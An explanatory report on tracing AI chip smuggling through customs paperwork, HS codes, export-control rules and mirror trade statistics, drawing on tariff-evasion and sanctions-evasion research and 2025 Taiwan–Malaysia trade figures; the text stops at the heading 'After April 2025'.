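# Customs records, mirror trade statistics and AI chip smuggling routes

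## What records does an AI server leave when it crosses a border?

AI chip smuggling is the shipment of advanced computing chips to buyers, chiefly in China, in breach of export controls. The chips are AI accelerators, which train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, H200, B200 and B300. Factories in Taiwan make most of them. Manufacturers in Taiwan, the United States and elsewhere mount them in AI servers, computers that hold several accelerators, commonly eight, and most smuggled chips travel in that form. Export control officials call it diversion when a controlled item is sent to a destination or user other than the one declared or permitted. A diverted server that travels as ordinary freight still leaves paperwork with its seller, its carriers and the customs services along the way. This paperwork produces two kinds of data that outsiders can use, national trade totals and records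 of individual shipments. Governments publish the totals, but many keep the shipment records closed.

The US controls that make diversion profitable began on 7 October 2022. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of smuggling volumes by the research institute Epoch AI, the 2023 revision tightened the limits and widened their scope. In April 2025 Commerce added a licence requirement for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier limits. The US lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted H20 imports. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, its equivalents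 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau. The change does not cover the faster B200 and B300. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that a rule of 16 November 2026 extends licensing to companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Scarcity raises resale prices, and Epoch AI values one broker's deal at about $50 million at manufacturers' prices and $103 million on resale.

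### The documents for one server

A Taiwanese assembler might sell a data centre company in Malaysia a server with eight H200s, which is worth several hundred thousand dollars. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a smuggling deal in which servers containing 2,400 of the older H100s were worth $120 million, or $400,000 for every eight chips.

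The first record is the buyer's purchase order, which lists the model, quantity, price, billing address and delivery address. The seller's staff check it, and usually only the two companies and their banks see it unless investigators obtain it by subpoena or search. The billing and delivery addresses can be in different countries. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) repeats another source's point that Nvidia reports revenue by billing location and does not have to disclose where its processors went. A server billed in Singapore and delivered to Malaysia therefore counts as Singapore revenue.

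Sellers of controlled hardware will usually also want an end-user statement. The buyer names the declared end user (the party that will use the goods), gives the site and purpose, and promises not to pass the machine on unlawfully. The seller compares the names with government blacklists and may visit the site. BIS sees the statement if the seller applies for a licence or if BIS later demands the seller's files.

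That statement was long the main check on sales to Malaysia, because a Malaysian company ordinarily needed no US licence before the November 2026 rule, which The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) listed as due on the 19th of that month. The main exception was that, since 17 November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence wherever it is located, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May 2026. So the seller had to find out who was behind the buyer, often with little to go on beyond the buyer's own answers. A pass-through company, which buys as if for itself and hands the goods to a hidden customer, gives its false answer at this stage.

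The exporter, or a freight forwarder or customs broker acting for it, then files an export declaration with Taiwanese customs, giving the server's goods code, value, weight and destination. Officers may select the consignment for inspection. The declaration stays confidential, but its figures go into Taiwan's published totals. If the server left from the United States instead, the exporter would file through the Automated Export System, a government database that also records the item's export control classification and its licence number, or the reason it needs none. US customs and BIS can search those entries, and the Census Bureau turns them into public statistics. A server flown straight from Taiwan to Malaysia produces no US export filing, even though US law still governs it.

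For lawful H200 sales to China under the January 2026 policy, Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a law firm's summary, lists export from the United States among the conditions for case-by-case review. A Taiwan-made chip must therefore enter the United States first, which creates US records of both its import and its export.

The airline or forwarder issues an air waybill, the contract of carriage, which names the shipper and the consignee (the receiver) and gives the number of pieces, the weight and a short description of the goods. Forwarders often combine several customers' cargo under one master waybill that names only the forwarders at each end, while the real sender and receiver appear on a house waybill. The carrier lists its cargo in a manifest for customs at the destination, where officers use it to choose what to inspect. If the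 server went by sea, a bill of lading and a ship's manifest would serve the same purposes, and in some countries the public could buy copies.

In Malaysia, the importer or its broker files an import entry with the goods code, value and country of origin. Customs officers check entries for duty and prohibited goods, but there is little duty to collect on AI servers. The general US rate on a complete AI server rack, for example, is zero. Malaysian agencies can consult the entry afterwards, but the public can see only the totals.

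If the server leaves Malaysia again, the Malaysian company becomes the exporter and files a new export declaration. Since July 2025, it must also apply for a permit if the server contains advanced US AI chips. Customs forms generally do not require serial numbers, so matching the machine that left with the one that arrived also requires company records. BIS does not automatically learn of the move either. Re-export to China requires its permission, but an exporter who intends to break the law will not apply for it. CNAS proposed in 2025 that BIS require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership of controlled chips, so that it could track them abroad.

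### Goods codes

The goods code on all these declarations comes from the Harmonized System (HS), an international classification of traded goods. All countries that use the system share the first six digits of each code, and each country may add more digits for its own tariff and statistics. Four six-digit codes matter for AI hardware.

| HS code | What it covers, in short | AI hardware that falls there |
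|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Complete servers, compute trays, whole racks |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Some add-on computing units |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Accelerator boards and cards |
| 8542.31 | Integrated circuits: processors and controllers | Bare processors, before mounting on a board |

The same accelerator can thus pass through three or four codes on its way from the chip factory to the data centre. Nvidia puts its DGX and HGX servers under 8471.50 and its accelerator cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. A social media post reproduced in the same article instead identifies 8471.80 as the code whose trade pattern looks like that of AI chips. An analyst who follows only one code may mistake a change in the form of the goods for a change in how much is traded.

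The codes also give little indication of how many AI chips a shipment contains. In *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (March 2026), a ruling on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, U.S. Customs and Border Protection placed both a single compute tray and the finished rack under 8471.50. Each tray has four graphics processors and the rack holds 18 trays, so one "unit" under that code can contain four accelerators or 72. It can also contain none, because ordinary servers fall under the same code. Value per unit helps to tell them apart if it is declared honestly.

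Boards are harder to classify than servers. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (2026) concerned the CMP 170HX, an Nvidia board for cryptocurrency mining. The importer had entered the boards under tariff code 8473.30, and customs had accepted it. After the importer sued over the duty, the government argued for 8543.90, a code for parts of miscellaneous electrical machines. The two sides agreed on what the product was but disagreed on how to read the tariff. The court settled on 8473.30 in January 2026, more than four years after the boards arrived.

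A product's tariff code can also depend on which components are missing. U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified an accelerator chassis as parts because it arrived without its processors, memory, firmware or interface cards, though the agency accepted that the working machine would meet the tariff's test for a computer unit. The agency's *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025) also placed that product under 8473.30. A shift between 8471 and 8473 in the trade figures can therefore have an innocent explanation, but a dishonest exporter also has some room to choose between the codes.

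The US government ran into the same imprecision when it tried to tax AI chips. In January 2026 President Trump's proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) imposed a 25 percent duty on certain advanced computing chips, with exemptions for chips that stay in US data centres and for several other domestic uses. The duty covers 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, but only for goods that meet set performance figures, as EY (2026) explains. These codes are for computers and computer parts, the form in which accelerators usually cross borders. A law firm's note, Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, adds that the duty does not overlap with the older US tariffs on Chinese semiconductors, which fall in chapters 28, 38 and 85 of the tariff. Chapter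 85 includes bare processors, under 8542.31.

### Control classifications

The US export control classification, a separate number that shows whether an item is controlled, is also based on performance. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, category 3A090 covers the chips, 4A090 covers the computers that contain them, and related ".z" entries cover controlled chips inside products that belong elsewhere on the list.

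The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The formula includes a factor of two because a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Regulators use the highest result across the number formats the chip supports. An H200 performs roughly 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, already counting multiplications and additions separately, so its TPP is about 1,980 × 8, or 15,800. The October 2023 rule set the main threshold at 4,800, with a lower one for chips with high performance relative to their area. According to Baker McKenzie, the January 2026 concession for China has limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth. The H200 is within both limits, but a B200, with a TPP of around 36,000, exceeds the first.

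An HS code and an export control classification can vary independently. Two servers under 8471.50 may look alike to a customs clerk although only one needs a licence. An H200 may fall under different HS codes when shipped as a board or inside a rack, but it is controlled either way. Published trade statistics follow the HS code, so no country's monthly totals separate out goods classified under 3A090.

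### Import, re-export, transshipment and transit

Whether the server appears in those totals depends on its legal status in each country. The totals include imports, which are goods that enter a country's trade through a customs entry. They also include re-exports, which are exports of goods that the country earlier imported. Re-exports usually count within total exports, and some trading hubs, including Singapore, publish them separately. Transshipment means moving goods through a third country on the way to their destination, typically with a change of aircraft or ship. Customs lawyers often reserve "transit" for goods that pass through on the same vehicle. Most statistical offices follow United Nations guidelines, which exclude goods merely passing through a country from its imports and exports.

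A server flown from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur can leave different trade records depending on what happens next. If a Malaysian company imports the server and sends it on a month later, Malaysia records an import and a re-export. If the waybill gives a final destination elsewhere and the server only changes planes, Malaysia's trade totals may omit it, while Taiwan's show an export to the destination the shipper declared. Such differences are one ordinary cause of mirror gaps, the mismatches between two countries' records of the same trade.

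Free zones, where a company can store goods or move them on without a full import declaration, complicate the count because some countries include them in the territory their statistics cover and others don't. The United States publishes one set of figures for goods on arrival and another for goods on release into the domestic market. The mining boards in the U.S. Court of International Trade case went through both stages. Atlas Power first brought them from China into a US foreign trade zone and then entered them for consumption, between October and November 2021. If it had shipped them abroad from the zone instead, there would have been no record of entry for consumption.

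An AI server may appear under different countries in import tables, depending on whether they sort by country of origin or country of dispatch. Workers in Mexico assembled the GB300 rack in the U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruling, installing Taiwanese trays, cooling, power and networking. The agency held that this work did not turn the trays into a new product, and it treated the rack as Taiwanese for trade remedy purposes.

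### Published totals and shipment records

National totals add up every declaration under a code for a given month and partner country. They include air freight and values, but not company names. Their categories can also be too broad to isolate AI servers. Tom's Hardware could follow Taiwan's exports to Malaysia only under heading 8471, which covers both laptops and AI servers. Six-digit figures separate out laptops but still combine ordinary servers with AI servers.

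The fullest account of shipment records is *Bill of Lading Data in International Trade Research* (Flaaen, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2021), in which US Federal Reserve economists examined more than a billion records sold by the data firm Panjiva. Each record can name the shipper and the consignee. US import records for a given day are reasonably complete within 10 to 14 days, whereas official monthly totals take more than 30 days after the month ends. The records also include cargo bound for other countries, which the economists had to filter out before comparing them with official imports.

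Publicly available US records have severe gaps for AI servers. Flaaen and colleagues found that these records cover only goods that travel by ship, and left semiconductors out of their own case studies because such goods tend to travel by air. The records also have no required field for value or HS code. Neither is among the 22 items of manifest data that the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lists for release, such as the carrier's code and the container's seal number. Panjiva uses software to estimate the HS code from the description of the goods, so a false description produces a false code. Companies can also keep their names out of the records. Under the rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, an importer's certificate of confidentiality lasts two years and is renewable. US export records omit the foreign buyer's name in any case, according to S&P Global's *Access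 U.S. customs trade data through bill of lading search*.

Coverage abroad depends on which governments release their data. Vendors sell records from India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Vietnam, Turkey and much of Latin America. The vendor ImportGenius also covers Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. In *Why Canadian Trade Data Should Be Made Public*, the company complains that Canada keeps its manifests closed. China's records were once on sale, but Flaaen and colleagues report that the country stopped releasing them as tensions with Washington rose in 2018 and 2019. Neither ImportGenius nor S&P Global lists Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. A researcher following the server from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur would find monthly trade totals for Taiwan and Malaysia but, from these vendors at least, no record of the flight that carried it.

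## How do mirror trade statistics work, and when do they reveal smuggling?

Mirror trade statistics compare the exporter's and the importer's records of the same trade. Taiwan publishes its exports to Malaysia, Malaysia publishes its imports from Taiwan, and in principle the two figures cover the same goods. A smuggler who deceives one customs service but not the other creates a difference between the figures. The economist Raymond Fisman, who helped develop the method, explains in NBER's *Measuring Tariff Evasion and Smuggling* that this happens because shippers have to tell officials what is in a container twice, once when it leaves and once when it arrives.

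Economists usually calculate the difference in logarithms, for one product, one pair of countries and one period:

raw gap = ln(imports reported by the importing country) − ln(exports reported by the exporting country)

If Malaysia reports importing $110 million of goods from Taiwan and Taiwan reports exporting $100 million to Malaysia, the raw gap is ln(110/100), or about +0.10. A gap of zero means that the records match, a positive gap means that recorded imports exceed recorded exports, and a negative gap means the reverse. Strictly, the mirror gap is what remains of the raw gap after an analyst allows for known causes. Some economists subtract the other way round, so readers need to check which convention a published gap uses.

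Zero has no logarithm, so the formula fails when one country records no trade, as often happens with smuggled goods. *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling* (Fisman and Wei, 2009) adds one to each figure before taking logs. That keeps the observation but makes the size of the gap depend on the units. If recorded imports are $30 million and recorded exports are zero, the gap is 17.2 when trade is measured in dollars and 3.4 when it is measured in millions of dollars. In such cases the plain difference in dollars is easier to interpret.

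### Innocent causes

Freight is the best-known innocent cause of gaps between two countries' trade figures. Most countries value exports at the port of departure but include freight and insurance in the value of imports. The International Monetary Fund allows 10 percent for this when it estimates one country's figures from its partner's, according to Biswas and Marjit in *Interpreting Trade Statistics in Regulated and Deregulated Markets*. Nitsch (2017) argues in *Trade Misinvoicing in Developing Countries*, a review for the Center for Global Development, that a flat correction adds its own distortions. The distortion would be serious for AI servers because they are worth so much for their weight. If freight and insurance add only 1 percent to the value of a $400,000 machine shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, dividing Malaysia's import figure by 1.10 gives a value about 8 percent below Taiwan's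 export figure, which makes it look as if some of the goods never arrived.

The two records also differ because of time lags, since goods that leave in December may arrive in January. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) compares annual totals to limit the effect. This helps less when trade is growing quickly. If exports double every year and goods take a month to clear customs in the importing country, the importer's annual total will be about 6 percent below the exporter's each year. Long lags are possible even for air freight, because servers flown from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur in hours can wait in a free zone for weeks.

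The two customs services may also record the same goods under different HS codes. An exporter might declare accelerator boards as parts (8473.30), while the importer's broker declares them as computer units (8471.80). The first code then shows a negative gap and the second a positive one. Adding the two codes together removes both gaps, but it would also hide deliberate misclassification.

Re-exports cause the largest innocent gaps. Exporters generally record the last destination they know of, while importers record the country of origin. Suppose a Taiwanese company sells a server to a Singapore distributor, which imports it and later resells it to Malaysia. Taiwan records an export to Singapore, Singapore records a re-export to Malaysia, and Malaysia records an import from Taiwan. Singapore's trade with Malaysia then has a negative gap, and Taiwan's has a positive one. Gaps can also arise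 when owners redirect a shipment in transit.

Re-exports through Hong Kong badly confused the figures for trade with China in the 1990s. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, found that Hong Kong reported over five times as much in re-exports to China as in exports of its own goods. China was supposed to credit the re-exports to their countries of origin, but its customs officers could not always tell them from Hong Kong's own goods. Taiwan added to the confusion because it banned direct trade with China and its exporters often listed Hong Kong as the destination.

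Governments tend to watch imports more closely than exports because imports are what they collect duty on, so importers' figures usually run higher than exporters' even after correcting for freight. This should matter less for AI servers, because most countries charge little or no duty on them.

### An invented example

In an invented example, companies in country T ship $100 million of AI servers to country M under code 8471.50, and both customs services record them correctly. The gap between T's and M's records is ln(100/100), which is zero. A company in M then sends $30 million of the servers on to country C in breach of export controls.

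M also has honest trade with C in ordinary computers ($20 million, under 8471.50) and computer parts ($50 million, under 8473.30). We ignore freight and delays, and assume for now that C records goods by the country that dispatched them. The table gives M's reported exports to C and C's reported imports from M, in millions of dollars.

| What happens on the second leg | 8471.50, exports / imports | Gap | 8473.30, exports / imports | Gap |
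|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter and importer both declare servers | 50 / 50 | 0 | 50 / 50 | 0 |
| Exporter declares parts, importer declares servers | 20 / 50 | +0.92 | 80 / 50 | −0.47 |
| Exporter and importer both declare parts | 20 / 20 | 0 | 80 / 80 | 0 |
| Only the importer declares the servers | 20 / 50 | +0.92 | 50 / 50 | 0 |
| Only the exporter declares the servers | 50 / 20 | −0.92 | 50 / 50 | 0 |
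| Nobody declares them | 20 / 20 | 0 | 50 / 50 | 0 |

If the declarations in both M and C are truthful, there is no gap between the two countries' figures, but M's computer exports to C visibly jump from $20 million to $50 million. If only one declaration is truthful, the gap is large. There is also no gap if both declarations are false but agree, or if nobody declares the crossing. In the last case, M's figures show $100 million of servers arriving and none leaving, which is also what they would show if every server were in use in a data centre in M.

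The price may still expose a smuggler who uses the same false code on both the export and import declarations. Nitsch describes a second method, which looks for declarations with unit values far outside the normal range for their code. It needs data from only one country, but the analyst must have access to individual declarations. A "computer part" worth $400,000 would stand out, unless the smuggler also misstated the quantity or value.

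A large volume of legitimate trade can also hide smuggling. Suppose M normally sends C $1 billion of ordinary computers instead of $20 million. If only the importer declares the same $30 million of smuggled servers, the gap is ln(1,030/1,000), or about 0.03, which is smaller than the usual allowance for freight.

The result also changes if C records imports by country of origin, because C then credits the $30 million to T, where the servers were made. If the servers are declared only on import, the M–C records match and the excess appears between T and C, even though the smuggler did not ship directly from T to C. If all declarations are truthful, M reports $50 million of exports to C under 8471.50 while C reports $20 million of imports from M, a gap of −0.92. An analyst who compares only the two countries on the suspected route can therefore miss real smuggling or mistake legal trade for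 it.

### Tariff evasion and missing imports

An error and a lie can produce the same gap, so economists look for patterns in the gaps. If traders are lying, gaps should be larger where lying is more profitable, whereas random errors should not vary with tax rates or corruption.

In a 1964 study of Turkey, which Biswas and Marjit summarise, Jagdish Bhagwati compared the country's import figures with its partners' export figures and attributed the differences to traders profiting from false invoices. A Turkish importer who understated an invoice paid less duty but had to buy the foreign currency for the undeclared amount on the black market, at a premium. With a duty of 50 percent and a premium of 20 percent, every $100 left off the invoice would save $50 and cost $20. Under-invoicing should therefore appear in goods whose duty exceeds the premium.

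Exporters can have the same kind of motive. Biswas and Marjit studied Indian exporters, who could sell undeclared dollars at home for more than the official rate. India devalued the rupee in June 1966, which reduced the profit from doing this. Four large partners recorded buying more from India than India recorded selling them, and this gap fell from $87.8 million in 1966 to $66.8 million in 1967, then widened again in 1968. Turkish exporters had the opposite incentive in the early 1980s, because the government subsidised exports. Nitsch recounts that some firms overstated their shipments or declared ones that never took place.

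Fisman and Wei tested this idea statistically. They compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China in 1998 with China's reported imports from Hong Kong that year, at the six-digit product level, and matched each product to its Chinese tax rate (tariff plus value-added tax). They kept 1,663 products after dropping those with missing data, inconsistent tax rates or almost no direct trade. The shortfall in China's reported imports grew by about 3 percent for each additional percentage point of tax.

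Fisman and Wei also worked out how importers cheated. The shortfall was larger when a similar product carried a lower tax, as it should be if importers were relabelling goods. Once they controlled for the tax on other goods in the same four-digit heading, the effect of a product's own tax rose from about 3 percent per percentage point to between 5 and 8 percent. They found some sign that importers understated prices, but no sign that importers understated the total quantity across all products. Most of the goods were therefore still declared, but under the wrong name or at the wrong price.

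A 1997 change in China's furniture taxes provided a small natural experiment. In 1996, tax rates within a four-digit furniture heading differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap in the trade records was 64 percent higher for the most heavily taxed items than for the least taxed. After China made the rates uniform in 1997, that difference shrank to about 3 percent. For products that were fully exempt from tariffs in 1998, the official tax rate had no effect on the gap.

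In the same data, the average gap across products was the opposite of what evasion would produce, with China's recorded imports above Hong Kong's recorded direct exports. This was probably because Chinese officers had counted some re-exports as Hong Kong goods. The total value of China's imports was about 14 percent below that of Hong Kong's direct exports, so the direction of the overall gap depended on whether one averaged across products or compared totals. The evidence of evasion came from differences in the gap between products, and it still held because officers had no reason to miscount re-exports more often for highly taxed goods.

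Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2008), in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, asked whether traders used Hong Kong to evade Chinese tariffs. On average, 23 percent of exports to China from the 29 economies they studied went through Hong Kong between 1996 and 2001. Chinese tariffs were the same on either route, so the detour offered no legal tax saving. Yet for each additional percentage point of tariff, the share shipped through Hong Kong was 0.29 percentage points higher. At the average tariff of 19 percent, this comes to 5.5 percentage points, or about a quarter of all the indirect trade.

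The paper also tests whether highly taxed goods might just have a greater need for middlemen. The effect fell to 0.11 when the analysis used only changes over time within each product, and it disappeared among products that almost always entered China tariff-free. The finding is useful for studying AI chip smuggling because the choice of route remains visible even when the export and import declarations agree. However, it is a statistical result about thousands of products, and most of the trade through Hong Kong had nothing to do with evasion.

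### Export controls reverse the incentive

A tariff evader lies to customs in the importing country, where the tax is due. An export-control evader has to get past customs in the exporting country. The destination may not object to the goods, so the importing country's data may be the more accurate of the two.

Antiquities are the best-studied example. Many countries forbid the export of old cultural objects without a permit. The United States generally lets them in duty-free, and US customs can seize objects that an importer misdeclares, so a smuggler has a reason to lie to customs in the source country but declare the objects accurately in the United States. Fisman and Wei (2009) compared US imports of antiques over 100 years old with the exports that each source country reported, for 162 countries between 1996 and 2005.

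The gap in antiques was wider for more corrupt countries, with a correlation of 0.52 in 2000. The link was stronger for countries with objects among the highlights of New York's Metropolitan Museum, a rough measure of how much there was to smuggle. Fisman and Wei found the same link between corruption and the gap for antiques entering Canada, Germany, Britain and Switzerland. They also ran the test on toys, which enter the United States duty-free, as antiques do, but which nobody needs to smuggle out. The toy gap was unrelated to corruption. Careless record-keeping in corrupt countries is therefore an unlikely explanation, since it should affect toys too.

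Their evidence comes almost entirely from comparing one country with another. The link was not statistically significant when they looked only at changes within each country, which they attribute to how little corruption scores move in ten years. In about two thirds of their observations, at least one side had recorded no trade. Acciai, Belloni and colleagues have since applied the method to Italy's cultural exports from 1994 to 2023, and found many objects in other countries' import records that do not appear in Italy's export records.

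Corruption at the destination also matters. Berger and Nitsch's *Gotcha! A Profile of Smuggling in International Trade* examined the world's five largest importers from 2002 to 2006, at the four-digit product level, and found that the gaps were highly correlated with corruption in both partner countries. Analysts therefore need to check case by case whether the importing country's customs service is honest, even where the law gives importers no reason to lie.

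Coal from eastern Ukraine is a wartime example. After Ukraine blockaded the Donbas region in March 2017, Russia reported a sharp rise in imports of anthracite, a hard coal, from Ukraine, while Ukraine reported exporting none to Russia, according to *The Undoing of Economic Sanctions*. Russia was not taking part in the blockade and had no need to hide the coal. Ukraine's recorded imports of Russian anthracite also rose from almost nothing, which suggests that some of the blockaded coal came back to Ukraine recorded as Russian.

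By the same logic, the incentive to misreport AI chips differs at each border. A pass-through company in Malaysia wants to look like a genuine buyer, so it has good reason to declare its server imports correctly. It misdeclares the goods when they leave Malaysia. Chinese customs doesn't enforce US law, so the importer's main incentive to misreport there is value-added tax, which was 13 to 17 percent on most goods in the 1998 data and gives some reason to understate the price. Under these conditions, the statistics would show no gap for shipments to Malaysia, and China would record more imports than other countries reported sending there.

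### Sanctioned goods that never reached Central Asia

The largest recent test of the method under export controls concerns Russia. The European Union and the United Kingdom cut off many exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and British and EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic promptly rose. All three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, and goods from Europe often cross Russia to reach them. Until February 2023, the EU allowed even sensitive goods to take that route.

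Chupilkin and colleagues compared the exports that EU countries and the UK reported sending to the three countries with the imports those countries reported. The two sides roughly matched from 2017 to 2021. In 2022 recorded imports fell by more than 40 percentage points relative to recorded exports, and they fell further in 2023. More than $2 billion of recorded exports each year did not appear in the import records. Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic had recorded between 89 and 110 percent of the vehicle parts that Europe reported exporting to them, but in 2022 they recorded 30 percent. For one group of engine parts, the figure fell from 95 percent to 17 percent.

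The likely explanation is that a Kazakh or Kyrgyz company ordered the goods, which were sent by lorry through Russia and never left it. RFE/RL's *How Central Asia Helps Russia Circumvent Sanctions* describes cargo being unloaded in Russia, where a Russian customer took ownership. The European exporter had filed a declaration naming a lawful destination, but nobody filed an import declaration in Central Asia because nothing arrived. In the invented example, this would correspond to T reporting $100 million of servers sent to M while M recorded only $70 million, a gap of −0.36.

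Several comparisons support this reading. The drop was about 30 percent larger for sanctioned industrial goods than for unsanctioned goods, and 18 percent larger for dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. The drop was only about 6 percent for other neutral neighbours of the customs union, plausibly because goods bound for them are recorded when they leave the union. Trade with India, which has no land border with the union, showed no significant change. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, the missing share of those goods declined relative to that of unsanctioned goods.

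This is stronger evidence than the cross-country studies offer, because the gap opened at a known date, on a known route and most widely for the goods that Russia could no longer buy directly. But the gap captures only part of the evasion. About half of the additional exports to the three countries went missing. The rest appears to have arrived, so it leaves no gap on the first leg, and much of it probably went on to Russia. Chupilkin and colleagues detected this onward trade because the three countries' exports of sanctioned goods to Russia rose much faster than their other exports. They found little sign that false product codes played a large part overall.

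The two routes did not undo the sanctions. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), a later version of the study, estimates that together they replaced less than 10 percent of the trade that sanctions had cut off, though they replaced more than half for numerous products. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that Russia's total imports of sanctioned products fell by 27 percent through 2023 despite substantial rerouting through third countries.

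### How much of the gap is noise?

Large gaps are common, and smuggling is only one possible explanation. Côte d'Ivoire reported $3.6 billion of cocoa exports to Germany over 20 years, while Germany reported more than twice as much, according to VoxEU's *The trade data gap*. Chile reported sending the Netherlands $16 billion more copper than the Netherlands recorded. A United Nations report attributed such differences partly to corruption and smuggling. Other analysts pointed to statistical errors and goods in transit through third countries. Transit is a plausible explanation for the Dutch gap because the country's ports serve much of Europe.

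Many estimates rest on the assumption that rich countries' figures are correct and that any difference comes from the poorer partner's misreporting. Tandon and Rao (2017), in *Trade Misinvoicing*, found large discrepancies between developed countries as well. Since these gaps occur even between countries with good statistical offices, a similar gap in a poorer country's trade is weak evidence of fraud.

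Nitsch goes further and concludes that estimates of total misreporting are largely a matter of faith. He argues mainly that the method works only if someone records the trade and at least some of the entries are true, so it misses goods that nobody declares and false entries that match on both sides. Aggregate figures add errors in either direction. An overstatement in one shipment can cancel an understatement in another, and a single false product code can count twice, as a shortfall under one heading and a surplus under another. He therefore warns against treating a measured gap as the minimum amount of misreporting.

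Fisman and Wei accept much of Nitsch's criticism. In the antiquities study, they declined to estimate the total volume of smuggling because importers' figures tend to exceed exporters' for all goods, including toys. The criticism therefore weakens estimates of the dollar value of smuggling more than it weakens findings like the one about Central Asia, where the normal gap was known before the sanctions began. For AI servers, the earlier record is a poor guide because trade has grown quickly and the goods have changed from boards to whole racks.

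### Chinese customs since late 2025

Since late 2025, Chinese customs has itself been acting against Nvidia chips, which weakens the case for trusting Chinese import data. That case assumed that customs did not object to the chips. An importer who expects officers to stop an H20 or H200 now has a reason to declare it as something else or not declare it at all. If the exporter also lies, the two declarations can easily match, particularly when one smuggling ring prepares both.

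This weakens the data but doesn't make them worthless. Import figures from before the change are unaffected. After it, the incentive depends on which products officers look for and how thoroughly they inspect. Some importers may still declare a server correctly under 8471.50 but omit the name of the chip, which the HS code doesn't require. They would deceive Chinese customs about the accelerators, but the shipment would still appear in China's import totals at the right value.

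Changes in the figures are harder to interpret. If China's recorded imports of servers fell after the crackdown, fewer machines might be arriving, or the same number might be entering under another code or undeclared. A shift from 8471.50 to 8473.30 would suggest relabelling, although suppliers also change the form in which they ship servers. Laptops could serve as a control, as toys did for antiquities, because they travel between many of the same countries and neither government is trying to stop them. If the gap for servers changed after late 2025 and the gap for laptops did not, a general change in record-keeping would be an unlikely cause.

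## What do national trade figures show about AI hardware going to Southeast Asia?

Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366 percent from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware, which took the figures from Taiwan's International Trade Administration. The same month, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington wanted servers to reach their stated destination and not "suddenly move to another ship", Fortune (2025) reported.

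Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator that Nvidia makes) in April 2025 and $6.45 billion from January to April, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (May 2025). It imported $4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to TrendForce.

### Conflicting figures for March 2025

The press accounts cite the same Taiwanese agency but give different figures for the same month. The table shows their figures in millions of dollars. The 2023 figure in the last row is calculated from the reported growth of 3,400 percent.

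| Account | Label | March 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, April 2025 | Computer systems | 3.4 | 401.9 | 1,873.9 |
| TrendForce, May 2025 | Computer systems | – | 161.2 | 2,401 |
| Tom's Hardware, May 2025 | GPUs | about 56 | – | 1,960 |

The accounts probably differ because they cover different product codes. Later revisions to the data are an unlikely explanation, since TrendForce's figure is 28 percent higher than the first row's for March 2025 but 60 percent lower for March 2024.

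The series in the first row appears to cover less than its label, which is all of heading 8471, including laptops. It shows $3.4 million for March 2023, far less than the $56 million of GPUs in the last row. Even adding Taiwan's exports of computer parts to Malaysia under heading 8473, which were $27 million that month, would leave the total below the GPU figure. The GPU series may follow code 8471.80. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, named that code in a post on X in April 2025 and credited the user whose chart later supplied the GPU figures. Neither outlet states the code for that chart.

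The largest percentage increases mostly reflect tiny starting points. Tom's Hardware calculated a rise of 55,117 percent since March 2023, but that month's total was only $3.4 million, enough for eight or nine AI servers at $400,000 each. The dollar amounts are more informative. All three accounts give a March 2025 total between $1.9 billion and $2.4 billion, and the two that include a figure for March 2024 show at least a fourfold rise over the year.

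TrendForce also repeats an estimate that Malaysia's GPU imports from February to April, worth $5.33 billion, equal 13 percent of Nvidia's projected quarterly revenue of $43 billion. This probably overstates Malaysia's share of Nvidia's sales, because the customs value of a server includes memory, power supplies, the casing and the assembler's margin, whereas Nvidia's revenue covers only what Nvidia sells.

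### After April 2025

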